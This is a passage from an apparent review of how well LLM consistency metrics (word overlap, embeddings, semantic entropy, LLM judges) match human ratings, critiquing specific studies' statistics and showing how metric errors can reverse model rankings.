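The 2025 paper has human labels that the earlier papers lack, but in these, people only marked answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and two fine-tuned versions of it as correct or incorrect. Both answers in a pair were correct for 32.6% of pairs from the original model, 32.5% from a version with ordinary fine-tuning, and 34.7% from a version fine-tuned on data from the new technique. The test set had only about 80 questions, so a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence of improvement. These percentages also can't test a consistency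 metric, because they exclude pairs of wrong answers that match.

### A large study with crowd workers

Wu and colleagues ran a much larger study, collecting 14,880 ratings from 2,976 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each person rated five answer pairs, each from a different prompt, on the six-level similarity scale.

Half of the 100 prompts came from CoQA, a collection of short stories with questions about them. The other half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of what real users had typed to chatbots. The researchers removed any prompts that a moderation tool had flagged, then drew 100 English prompts at random from the rest. They discarded 48 of these by hand, including 14 about coding, nine about the model itself, and three that asked for more than 1,500 words, so the sample left out some common and difficult uses.

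Each prompt went to only one of three small open models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) or Gemma 2 (9 billion). That model answered the prompt ten times at its default temperature.

Ten answers to each of 100 prompts make 4,500 pairs. The paper gives two figures for how many of these were unique, 2,938 and 756. The first must be right, because it is the sum of the counts for the three models, and 14,880 ratings would give each of 2,938 pairs about five ratings, the minimum that the researchers describe. The second is the number of unique answers, which they seem to have repeated in the wrong place.

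The next table shows the Spearman correlations between four metrics and the average human rating of each pair. The embeddings come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model published in 2018. The rows run from the shortest answers to the longest.

| Model and prompts | Average answer length in tokens | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stories | 19 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
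| Gemma, stories | 19 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, real users | 37 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama, real users | 46 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, stories | 49 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, real users | 134 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All pairs | 53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that embeddings match human ratings best in most cases. That is true for Llama and for Gemma on real prompts, but embeddings came last on both sets of Mistral's answers. The overall lead for embeddings also depends on pooling all the pairs. The simple average of the correlations for the six groups is 0.69 for embeddings and ROUGE, 0.68 for BERTScore and 0.67 for BLEU, which ranks second in the pooled results. These differences are too small to justify picking one metric over another.

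Correlations with human ratings were lower on real users' prompts in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The drop was between 0.14 and 0.25 for Llama and Gemma. For Mistral it was 0.13 at most, and BLEU's correlation was slightly higher on the real prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the drop may occur because researchers usually develop metrics on artificial test questions.

Answer length might explain this just as well. Mistral's answers to the story questions were about as long as Llama's answers to real users, and the metrics did about equally badly on both, with average correlations of 0.60 and 0.64. Longer answers contain more details that can differ and are less likely to repeat word for word. The study can't separate these explanations. If length is the cause, metrics would do even worse on answers of several hundred words.

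Some individual prompts show how the embedding score went wrong. The researchers list four with large errors, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Prompt | People | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| A question about what "Williams" became by winning | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| A request to "resume" a named book, probably meaning summarise | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| A request to write about introversion and a small circle of friends | 0.77 | 0.51 |
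| A request for a recipe for a unique dessert | 0.30 | 0.63 |

In the first three cases, the embedding score made the model look less consistent than people thought it was. In the dessert recipe case, it made the model look more consistent than people thought, which is a more worrying error. The embeddings may have been close because recipes for different desserts have the same format and much of the same vocabulary, but people could see that the model had suggested different desserts.

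### Weaknesses in the human ratings

Wu and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest rating of each pair and averaged the rest, usually three out of five. This protects against careless raters, but it can discard the rating of the only careful one. If four people give a pair 5 and the fifth gives it 1 after noticing that the answers contradict each other, the pair's score is still 5.

Dropping these ratings probably also raised alpha to the reported 0.72. If each rating is the pair's true value plus normally distributed noise, the middle three of five ratings have only 36% of the variance around the true value that all five would have. An alpha of 0.72 for the middle three would then correspond to about 0.45 for all five, far below the usual minimum of 0.8. This is a rough estimate, since ratings on a six-level scale don't follow a normal distribution.

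Noisier ratings would explain part of the metrics' shortfall. On the pairs that people rated, an alpha of 0.72 with three ratings per pair would limit a perfect metric's correlation to 0.94. The lower estimate would limit it to about 0.88. Noise matters less once the researchers average the ratings into a score for each answer, because each score draws on nine pairs. The shortfall at that level is therefore more likely to come from the metrics themselves.

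Each prompt went to only one model, which makes differences between models hard to interpret. Embeddings correlated with human ratings at 0.91 on Llama's answers to story questions but at 0.53 on Mistral's. Mistral's answers may be harder to score, or Mistral may have received harder questions. Prompts were assigned at random, which would balance their difficulty across models if there were enough of them, but each combination of model and prompt type had only about 17. If prompts are the independent units, the confidence interval around 0.53 runs from near 0 to about 0.8. It is probably somewhat narrower, because pairs within a prompt add some information. With so few prompts, and different ones for each model, the study also can't show which of the three models is the most consistent.

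### The score fitted to human ratings

Wu and colleagues compared scores for individual answers as well as for pairs. An answer's score was its average similarity to the other nine. Embeddings were again the best of the metrics that compare answers, with a correlation reported as 0.80 in one place in the paper and 0.81 in another. BERTScore, BLEU, ROUGE and semantic entropy did less well.

The researchers' own method, a weighted sum of 16 token-probability scores, reached 0.82. They claim only that it performs as well as embeddings, which is sensible because a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 on 100 prompts could easily be due to chance.

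Even a tie may overstate the new method's performance, because the researchers fitted its 16 weights to the human ratings but did not fit the other metrics. A fairer comparison would have used a weighted sum of BERTScore, BLEU, ROUGE and embeddings, fitted in the same way. These four metrics make different errors, so the combination would probably have done better than embeddings alone.

They did test the fitted score on answers they had not used for fitting. They divided the data into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. But they say they split the data by answer, and they don't mention keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same part. If they split the answers at random, then on average about eight of the nine other answers to a test answer's prompt were used for fitting.

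When a model gives answers A and B to the same prompt, people's rating of that pair counts toward the scores of both. If A is in the fitting data and B is in the test data, B's score is partly based on ratings already used for fitting. Exact copies are a more serious problem. Only 756 of the 1,000 answers were unique, and identical answers to the same prompt have the same token probabilities and the same human score, so testing on a copy of an answer in the fitting data isn't a test on new data.

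A sum with only 16 weights can't memorise much, so the effect may be small. But an effect of only 0.01 or 0.02 would remove the lead. Wu and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone could repeat the analysis with whole prompts held out.

The single scores are safer evidence than the combined score because they involved no fitting. The average gap between the top candidate token and the next few scored only 0.37, but the highest token entropy scored 0.75, not far below embeddings. So token probabilities contain a good deal of information about whether people will find the answers consistent, whatever the exact value of the combined score.

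The fitted score is also fast to calculate. It took 0.0044 seconds for the 1,000 answers, compared with 23 seconds for embeddings, 47 for semantic entropy and 2,649 for BERTScore. These times exclude generating the answers, which took half an hour. Generating one answer per prompt instead of ten would save more time, but the researchers could not establish how many answers they would need to train a score that works this way.

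### Whether 0.80 is good

The two teams draw opposite conclusions from similar correlations. Raj and colleagues (2022) took a correlation of 0.70 for entailment as a sign that their scores measure consistency as people understand it, whereas Wu and colleagues took 0.80 for embeddings as a sign that the existing metrics are "meaningfully different" from human judgement. Wu and colleagues call for wider use of human ratings, and point out that a correlation considered strong in other fields may not be good enough for evaluating language software.

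A correlation can be converted into how often a metric and human raters agree on which of two randomly chosen answers is more consistent with the model's other answers to its prompt. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a metric with a Spearman correlation of 0.80 gives the same order as people about 80% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.70 about 75% of the time. Guessing would give the same order 50% of the time.

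An error rate of one in five seems acceptable for finding prompts that deserve a closer look, but too high for rejecting individual answers automatically. Many of the comparisons behind that rate are easy, because they pair an answer to a factual question with an answer to an open one. Neither team reports how well the metrics order the answers to a single prompt, where the error rate is likely to be higher.

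### Why the studies disagree about word overlap

ROUGE correlated with human labels at about 0.3 in the studies by Raj and colleagues and at 0.73 in the study by Wu and colleagues, where BLEU reached 0.74. Identical answers are a likely cause of the difference, because any metric can score them correctly, which inflates the correlation.

Of the 4,500 pairs, 1,562 were repeats of some kind (737 from Gemma, 659 from Llama and 166 from Mistral). If all of these repeats contained identical answers, a metric that ranked them highest and ordered the other 2,938 pairs at random would have a Spearman correlation of 0.71, the same as BERTScore's.

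That is an upper limit, because some of the 1,562 were copies of pairs whose answers differed. If a model gives one answer six times and another four times, 24 of the 45 pairs are copies of the same mismatch. It's also unclear whether the correlations include the repeated pairs. The researchers describe correlations over all 4,500 pairs, but in an appendix they write that they "excluded all identical pairs of responses from further study", which may refer only to the collection of ratings.

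If the repeated pairs were included, they would explain both the high correlations for Gemma and Llama and why the four metrics looked so alike. This is an inference from the counts, and the researchers don't test it.

Repeated answers can't be the whole explanation, however. Mistral rarely repeated itself, and its answers to real users averaged 134 tokens, so very few of them can have been identical. On these answers, BLEU still had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings and ROUGE 0.52, compared with 0.51 for embeddings. Word overlap therefore did about as well as embeddings even when few answers were identical, and much better than in the other team's studies. At least three other differences between the studies could account for the rest.

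First, the two teams may have calculated ROUGE differently. Raj and colleagues (2022) report an average ROUGE-1 consistency of 0.2% or 0.3% for sampled answers from the OPT models. An ordinary ROUGE-1 score would be much higher, because two English sentences about the same subject nearly always share some words, even if only "the" and "is". The later papers have a similar discrepancy. For what seem to be the same answers from text-davinci-003, the ROUGE-1 score was 15.6% in 2023 and the ROUGE-L score was 41.1% in 2025. ROUGE-L can't be higher than ROUGE-1 for the same pair, because it counts only the shared words that appear in the same order in both texts. Both discrepancies would make sense if the earlier figures were the share of pairs above some cut-off. A metric that scores almost every pair 0 can't rank them, so its correlation with human ratings would be low even if the underlying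 word counts were useful.

The teams also asked people different questions. The volunteers judged whether answers were equivalent, while the crowd workers rated how similar they were on a scale that gives contradictory answers partial credit for shared details. The crowd workers' ratings are therefore closer to a count of shared words.

Finally, the answers varied for different reasons. Wu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, so when a model changed its wording, it had often changed its meaning too. Raj and colleagues reworded questions about common misconceptions, and a model often copies the words of the question into its answer. In an example from the 2025 paper, Llama 2 7B Chat was asked whether a victim of domestic violence in the US can drop the charges. It answered one wording by saying that the victim "cannot drop the charges", and another by saying that "the charges can be dropped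 by the victim". The answers contradict each other but share most of their key words. This may be the most important difference for anyone choosing a metric, because it suggests that word overlap is a poor choice for testing reworded prompts, even if it works tolerably well for repeated ones.

The two teams' results on entailment are also hard to reconcile. Entailment did much better than BERTScore in Raj and colleagues (2022), but Wu and colleagues did not test it on answer pairs. They used an entailment model only as part of semantic entropy, which did worse than embeddings. Entropy describes a whole set of answers, so it may have been at a disadvantage in a comparison of scores for single answers. Their entailment model was also older and smaller than the one Raj and colleagues used. Testing entailment directly on the published ratings, with and without the identical pairs, would settle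 more of the disagreement than another small study.

### Current models and long answers

No study from 2026 seems to have repeated either of these comparisons using current models or long answers. Researchers now report consistency scores for much newer models, as Dalla Pria and colleagues did for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but all the comparisons of metrics with human ratings used models from 2024 or earlier.

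*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) describes the closest recent check. Two experts scored 100 lists of five answers from models that answer questions about images. They based each score on how the answers grouped by meaning, and settled disagreements through discussion. An LLM judge scored the same lists, half with a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and half with a large one. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the experts' scores, and the paper calls the judge a robust proxy for human grouping.

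The other figures are less reassuring. The judge gave exactly the same score as the experts on 66 lists and was one point off on another 25. Its average error was 0.49 points, so its scores for the remaining nine lists must have been off by about 2.7 points on average, which is probably a serious error for a list of only five answers. The check covers only one kind of metric, so it can't show whether embeddings or word overlap would have done better.

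In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), three people judged whether one step of a solution implied another, but they judged only 55 pairs. Faghih and colleagues (2026) collected many more human judgements, but these were of reworded questions rather than answers.

The older correlations may not hold for newer models. Even among three models of about the same age, the correlation for embeddings ranged from 0.51 to 0.91, depending on the model and the prompts. Newer models also tend to write longer answers, and the metrics did worst on the longest answers tested. Akgul, a co-author of the large study, draws on it in *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)* to recommend that companies periodically check their metrics against human judgement, especially when they move to a new subject or after a major update to the model.

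## Correct answers and LLM judges as substitutes for human raters

Collecting human ratings of answer pairs is slow and expensive, which is probably why so few studies have done it. Many researchers instead check a consistency metric against an answer key, assuming that a model is less consistent when it is wrong. Others use a language model to rate the answers.

### Predicting correct answers

The usual measure of how well a score predicts errors is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). McCabe and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

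Suppose a model answers five questions. It gets two wrong, with semantic entropies of 1.5 and 0, and three right, with entropies of 0.8, 0 and 0. Comparing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer with an entropy of 1.5 has a higher entropy than all three right answers. The wrong answer with an entropy of 0 is lower than one right answer and tied with the other two, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.67.

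Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy in this way with Meta's OPT models, on trivia questions and questions about short stories. It predicted errors better than the entropy of the exact texts (with or without an adjustment for length), the average word overlap between answers, and asking the model whether its answer was true. Its advantage was greater with larger models. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) continued this work in *Nature* and also tested a version that uses the share of answers in each cluster instead of their probabilities. Both versions tracked how often models made up false answers.

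Semantic entropy still works on recent models. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, tested eight open models from four developers on 6,000 questions in maths, science, general knowledge and trivia. The average AUROC was 0.81 with three answers per question, 0.82 with five and 0.83 with ten. Chejarla broke ties using the confidence that the models stated in their answers. Without this tie-breaking, the averages were 0.73, 0.77 and 0.78.

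This is good enough for a useful warning. A user who accepted an answer only when all five samples agreed would have accepted 72.5% of the answers. Of those, 7.9% would have been wrong, compared with about 23% of all answers. But the user would still have accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers.

### Why predicting errors is a poor test of equivalence

A consistency metric can be perfectly accurate and still have a low AUROC. Suppose the metric only says whether a model repeated its answer. If the model repeats a share g of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, then

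AUROC = ½(1 + g − f)

Chejarla measured both shares by drawing a second answer from the same model. On a set of school science questions, the models repeated 98% of their right answers and 77% of their wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of only 0.61. The AUROC was low because of these repeated mistakes and not because of errors in judging equivalence, since the questions were multiple-choice and the program only had to compare letters.

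A metric can also get a higher AUROC by judging equivalence less accurately. If g is 0.9 and f is 0.4, an accurate metric has an AUROC of 0.75. If another metric wrongly treats half of the repeated errors as different answers, perhaps because the model words its wrong guesses less consistently than its correct answers, f falls to 0.2 and the AUROC rises to 0.85.

Something like this may have happened in Chejarla's experiments. The main tests counted two short answers as the same only if their texts matched, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Chejarla then tried an entailment model, which could also match paraphrases such as "yale" and "yale university". A manual check found that most of the pairs it merged did mean the same, but the AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points on the two trivia tasks for every agreement-based method. The entailment model's wrong merges could also have caused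 the fall, but Chejarla did not test their effect.

Replacing one of the three answers with one from another developer's model raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.85. Depending on the task, the other model repeated the first model's mistakes 19% to 44% of the time, while another answer from the first model repeated them 41% to 77% of the time. So if consistency metrics were judged by how well they predict errors, some of the best would compare two models' answers, even though such comparisons don't measure how consistent either model is.

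Some questions also have many correct answers. McCabe and colleagues prepared a set of 131 questions, some with hundreds of acceptable answers. If a model gave ten different correct answers to one of those with many acceptable answers, their entropy would be the highest possible for ten answers. A test based on correctness would count that high entropy as an error, even though it accurately measured how much the answers varied.

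The relationship between consistency and accuracy depends on the questions. In the 2022 study by Raj and colleagues, accuracy was almost unrelated to people's labels of consistency (a correlation of −0.10, with a 95% interval from about −0.29 to 0.10). Those questions were about common misconceptions, and a model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it. The relationship was clear in Chejarla's study, which used more ordinary questions.

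Whole models can also rank differently on consistency than on quality. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, asked five models 270 questions from real users, ten times each. Three LLM judges graded the answers and picked out the passages that supported each grade. An entailment model then compared these passages between answers, and a prompt counted as consistent if its average score was above 0.5.

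| Model | Average quality (1–10) | Prompts answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 97.4% |

Spearman's correlation between the two columns is exactly 0. Without Llama 4 it would be 1, so five models are too few to show how quality and consistency are related in general. But Llama 4 was clearly both the most consistent model and the worst.

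High grades for quality didn't guarantee consistency either. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 gave two answers that each scored at least 9 out of 10, but one said HTTPS guarantees encryption and validation of the domain, while the other said it guarantees only encryption.

### Human checks of semantic clusters

Semantic entropy can be tested more directly by checking whether the answers in a cluster mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on story questions. How good these accuracies are depends on how many of the answers were equivalent. If 90% of pairs were equivalent, a program that called every pair equivalent would be right 90% of the time.

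Chejarla's check, from November 2026, covered only pairs that the entailment model had merged. In a random sample of 200 such pairs, 175 merges were acceptable, 9 were debatable and 16 (8%) were clearly wrong. Given the sample size, the true rate of clearly wrong merges is probably between 5% and 13%. Ten of the 16 involved short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", or "bagpuss" and "casper". If a model gave one name in such a pair half the time and the other name the rest of the time, the program would score it as perfectly consistent.

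One person did all the labelling, and the entailment model was a smaller version of the one Kuhn and colleagues used. Chejarla expects a larger model to avoid most of these errors. The check also can't measure how often the model failed to merge answers with the same meaning, an error that would make consistency scores too low. Someone would have to label a sample of the pairs the model kept apart to measure that.

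One check measures how often the software is right across all pairs, and the other measures how often it is right when it merges a pair, so comparing them doesn't show that clustering has got worse since 2023. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs are equivalent, and the software merges 18 of them along with two pairs that differ. It is right on 96% of all pairs but on only 90% of its merges.

Other tests of semantic entropy can miss clustering errors. For example, McCabe and colleagues checked their ten-answer estimates against an estimate from 100 answers. If the software wrongly groups answers that name two different fruits, it can do so in both samples, and the estimates will agree.

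Kim and colleagues checked 50 pairs of responses by hand before choosing a metric. They judged that entailment matched their own view better than BERTScore or sentence embeddings did. This is some evidence that entailment works on current models' advice, but with only 50 pairs they could detect only large differences between metrics.

### Requiring every answer to be right

Another approach is to grade every answer against a key and count a question as passed only if all the model's answers to it are right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) is a recent test of this kind. If a question has only one correct answer, a model that passes has also been consistent, so there is no need to compare its answers with each other. The earlier comparison of triage systems used this approach, counting the scenarios that each system got right on all ten runs.

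This measure can distinguish between models with the same average accuracy. If a model is right 96% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get all five tries right on only 0.96⁵ ≈ 82% of questions. A perfectly consistent model that always fails the same 4% of questions will get all five tries right on the other 96%.

The pass rate combines consistency with accuracy, though. A model fails whether it gives the same wrong answer every time or five different wrong answers. The pass rate also requires an answer key, which rules out the disputed legal cases and much of the personal advice for which consistency matters. Unless the questions are multiple choice, someone still has to decide whether each answer matches the key. This is easier than comparing answers with each other, because ten answers need ten comparisons instead of 45 and people have already checked the key.

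### A judge's agreement with itself, other judges and people

LLM judges can rate answers without an answer key. A judge's ratings can agree with its own earlier ratings of the same answers, with other judges' ratings, or with human ratings, but only agreement with human ratings directly shows that the judge can replace human raters.

Three studies compare these kinds of agreement. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small LLM judges and nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each LLM judge scored every answer three times. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three LLM judges and three senior law students rate how thoroughly GPT-5.4 reasoned about free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, compared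 five LLM judges with 94 users, who rated a model's responses for helpfulness and privacy protection.

| Agreement | Tiwari | Raina and colleagues | Wu, Kaushik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with itself | same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers | – | – |
| Judges with each other | correlation 0.53 | alpha 0.41 | high |
| Judges with people | correlations 0.28 and 0.34 | correlations 0.16 to 0.33 | low |
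| People with each other | average correlation 0.97 | alpha 0.09 | low |

In all three studies, LLM judges agreed with each other more than with people. They may share mistakes because they were trained on similar text. But the judges in these studies rated quality, not equivalence, and each study has weaknesses.

Tiwari's study gives the clearest example of a judge that is repeatable but not valid. Llama-3-8B nearly always repeated its own score, but its correlation with the human average was only 0.275, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed so closely that noise in their ratings can't explain the mismatch. However, all the answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny and very old by current standards, and both judges were small models from 2024. Tiwari also doesn't report the judges' temperature. At a temperature of 0,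 a judge would be expected to repeat nearly all its scores, however inaccurate they were.

Raina and colleagues conclude that their judges were "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation". That seems too strong, because the students barely agreed with each other. If the students' alpha of 0.09 is roughly the repeatability of one rater, the average of three raters has a repeatability of 0.23, and even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with that average at only √0.23 = 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 would then correspond to about 0.69 with noise-free ratings, and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 to about 0.33. These are rough figures from only 22 cases, but GPT-5.5 may be a much better judge than its raw correlation suggests.

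The students' alpha is low partly because their ratings fell in a narrow range, mostly 4s and 5s. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and they ranked the study's three prompts in the same order as the judges did. The judges also did not always agree with each other more than the students did. Their alpha for conciseness was 0.08, compared with 0.11 for the students.

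In the privacy study, low agreement among the users could likewise reflect real differences in what people consider private, and when people disagree, no single judge can match all of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared 13 models with 677 people who rated how private various texts were, and the models agreed more closely with the average rating than with individual people. But the models tended to choose 3 or 4 on a five-point scale, while people more often chose 1 or 2, so a judge can rank texts roughly correctly and still give misleading scores.

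Some disagreement between judges comes from models favouring their own answers. Kim and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave its own answers the highest average score, and they averaged the scores of three judges to reduce this bias. The judges also disagreed on matters of fact, such as whether an answer gave forbidden help. When users asked how to get round a platform's restrictions, Llama 4 gave such help in five of ten runs according to GPT 5.5, three according to Gemini 3.1 and one according to Claude 4.7.

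Asking the same judge several times may barely improve its accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes from repeated runs of one judge on deliberately difficult comparisons. A small Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and only 48.2% with five, because its errors were so similar from run to run. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

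Yang and colleagues also reversed the order in which judges saw two answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases. Reversing the order is an easy way to check a judge of equivalence. Whether two answers mean the same thing doesn't depend on their order, so a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong one of the two times. The check can't find errors that the judge makes in both orders.

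### A coefficient that describes the test more than the judge

A judge can also seem better or worse than it is because of the answers it rates. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this for KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing. KR-20 measures how far the questions in a test rank students in the same way. For an LLM judge, the answers take the place of the students, and the items on a checklist take the place of the questions. The formula is

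KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²), summed over the items j

where K is the number of checklist items, pⱼ is the share of answers that the judge says contain item j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores.

A judge that never makes a mistake can have a KR-20 of 0 or 1, depending on how the items are distributed among the answers. Suppose each of ten items appears in half of the answers, so the item variances sum to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If the items are scattered among the answers at random, the variance of the total scores, s², is also 2.5 and KR-20 is 0. If half of the answers contain all ten items and the other half contain none, s² is 25 and KR-20 is 1.

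Zhu tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 180 short answers to science questions. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 when calculated from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 when calculated from the error-free labels.

The two values were so close partly by luck. If the judge's errors had been spread at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47, but they were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. More generally, in Zhu's simulations, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the error rate stayed fixed at 4.72%. This is the same range restriction that affects correlations. A judge with a 10% error rate could get almost the same value as one with a 20% error rate (0.451 and 0.457) if they rated different sets of answers.

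Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels, and reporting the judge's two error rates. This judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of the items missing from an answer, but wrongly rejected only 0.1% of those present. If a judge of equivalence had the same error rates, it would mark 10.4% of non-equivalent pairs as equivalent, and a true pairwise agreement of 0.40 would be measured as about 0.46.

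Without correct labels, researchers can still test how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions by rewording them. Repeating the same instructions shows only how much the verdicts vary at random. Whoever uses the judge will still have to choose one wording and accept any bias it introduces.

### Whether repeatability limits validity

According to classical test theory, the statistical theory behind educational and psychological tests, poor repeatability limits validity. For the same reason that rater noise creates a ceiling, a judge with a repeatability of R can't have a correlation with people's ratings above √R. For Buskila's judge, which had a repeatability of 0.69 on one set of medical questions, the limit would be 0.83. A highly repeatable judge may still have no correlation with people's ratings.

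*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) proves that two properties of a judge, invariance and sensitivity, place no limit on each other. This seems to contradict the classical claim, but that claim is about a different pair of properties.

| | First property | Second property |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | Repeatability: the share of the variance in scores that is not random noise | Validity: how closely the scores correlate with what they are meant to measure |
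| Chen and colleagues | Invariance: the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it | Sensitivity: the probability that a verdict changes after an edit that should change it |

A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Its classical repeatability is undefined because its scores have no variance. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

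The two claims are compatible. Chen and colleagues define a valid judge as one with both invariance and sensitivity, so a judge with poor invariance can't be valid under their definition either. They prove that we can't infer anything about a judge's sensitivity from good invariance.

Their proof also uses an imaginary judge that can treat the two kinds of edit differently. A real judge receives only the text, and random noise in its verdicts will usually lower both invariance and sensitivity. If an otherwise perfect judge reverses 10% of its yes-or-no verdicts at random, both fall to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

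The experiments are more informative than the proof. Seven LLM judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. All seven were better at detecting when a claim had been broadened to cover more situations than when it had been made more certain.

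This is a different task from judging equivalence, so the percentages may not carry over. But two answers from the same model often differ in the way these edits do, such as "this may help" and "this helps". The same design would also work for testing a judge of equivalence. Researchers could start with two answers that both say to see a doctor today. The judge should still call them equivalent when one is reworded, but different when "today" is changed to "next week" in one of them.

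### The case for LLM judges

People disagree with each other too, so it may be unfair to expect a judge to agree with them perfectly. A more reasonable standard is that it agrees with people as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this standard into the alternative annotator test, which leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater did, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost.

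Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on two datasets. On answers to technical questions, the best judge had a kappa of 0.62 with the human raters, compared with 0.56 for a person left out of the group. On a broader set of comparisons, the best judge had 0.75 and people had 0.92. The best judge did better than a person only on the dataset where people agreed less. That result is less impressive because a standard based on human agreement is easiest to meet when the human ratings are poor.

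Guerdan and colleagues (2025) describe another difficulty, which they call rating indeterminacy. Sometimes more than one rating is reasonable, but raters have to choose one. With a pair like "see a doctor today" and "see a doctor soon", the test could penalise a judge for a defensible choice. Letting raters select every rating they consider reasonable would make the test fairer.

Agreement with people can also make a judge look too good. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only surface features of the texts, such as length. On five public sets of labels, these predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular chatbot benchmark. Similarly, when people label whether two texts are equivalent, their labels may depend on how many words the texts share. One precaution is to report how well a simple count of shared words predicts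 the labels on the same pairs.

LLM judges have agreed with people about equivalence more than the studies of quality would suggest. Judge-based scores correlated at 0.83 with people's labels in the 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, and at 0.80 with experts' scores in the 2026 study of questions about images. Deciding whether two short texts match is probably easier than deciding how good a legal argument is.

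However, both studies were small, and Raj and colleagues shortened the answers first. An alternative annotator test on pairs of long answers from current models would be stronger evidence. The ratings from the 2,976 crowd workers aren't suitable because each person rated only five pairs. The test would need at least three people to rate the same few hundred pairs, including enough contradictory pairs to show whether the judge detects them.

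## Choosing a model by its consistency score

An agreement function can match people's labels well across a whole set of answer pairs and still rank two models in the wrong order. For a fair comparison, its error rate has to be about the same for each model, and a test on pairs pooled across models doesn't check this.

### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

Liu's formula for the expected score from an LLM judge applies to any agreement function. It can be written with error rates, where t is the share of a model's answer pairs that are truly equivalent, a is the share of those pairs that the function misses, and b is the share of the different pairs that it wrongly matches:

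observed score = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

The function might make few mistakes on a terse model's answers but often classify two of a wordy model's long answers as different when they mean the same thing.

| Model | True rate t | Missed equivalences a | False matches b | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Wordy | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

When the function misses 20% of the wordy model's equivalent pairs, that model scores about 0.08 lower than the other, even though it is more consistent. With everything else unchanged, it scores lower at any miss rate above about 10%.

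Researchers could easily miss the problem in a validation study. If they pooled equal numbers of pairs from the two models, the function would be right on 89% of them, and its correlation with people's yes-or-no labels would be 0.70, as high as Raj and colleagues (2022) reported for entailment.

When the candidates are all fairly consistent, missed equivalences distort the scores much more than false matches do, because few pairs actually differ and could be matched wrongly. At t = 0.85, an extra percentage point of misses changes the score nearly six times as much as an extra point of false matches. A company could estimate both error rates and correct the scores by having people label some pairs from each model.

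The existing human ratings can't show whether any metric ranks models as people would. Each of the two studies by Raj and colleagues used answers from a single model, and Wu and colleagues gave each prompt to only one of their three models.

### Rankings that change with the agreement function

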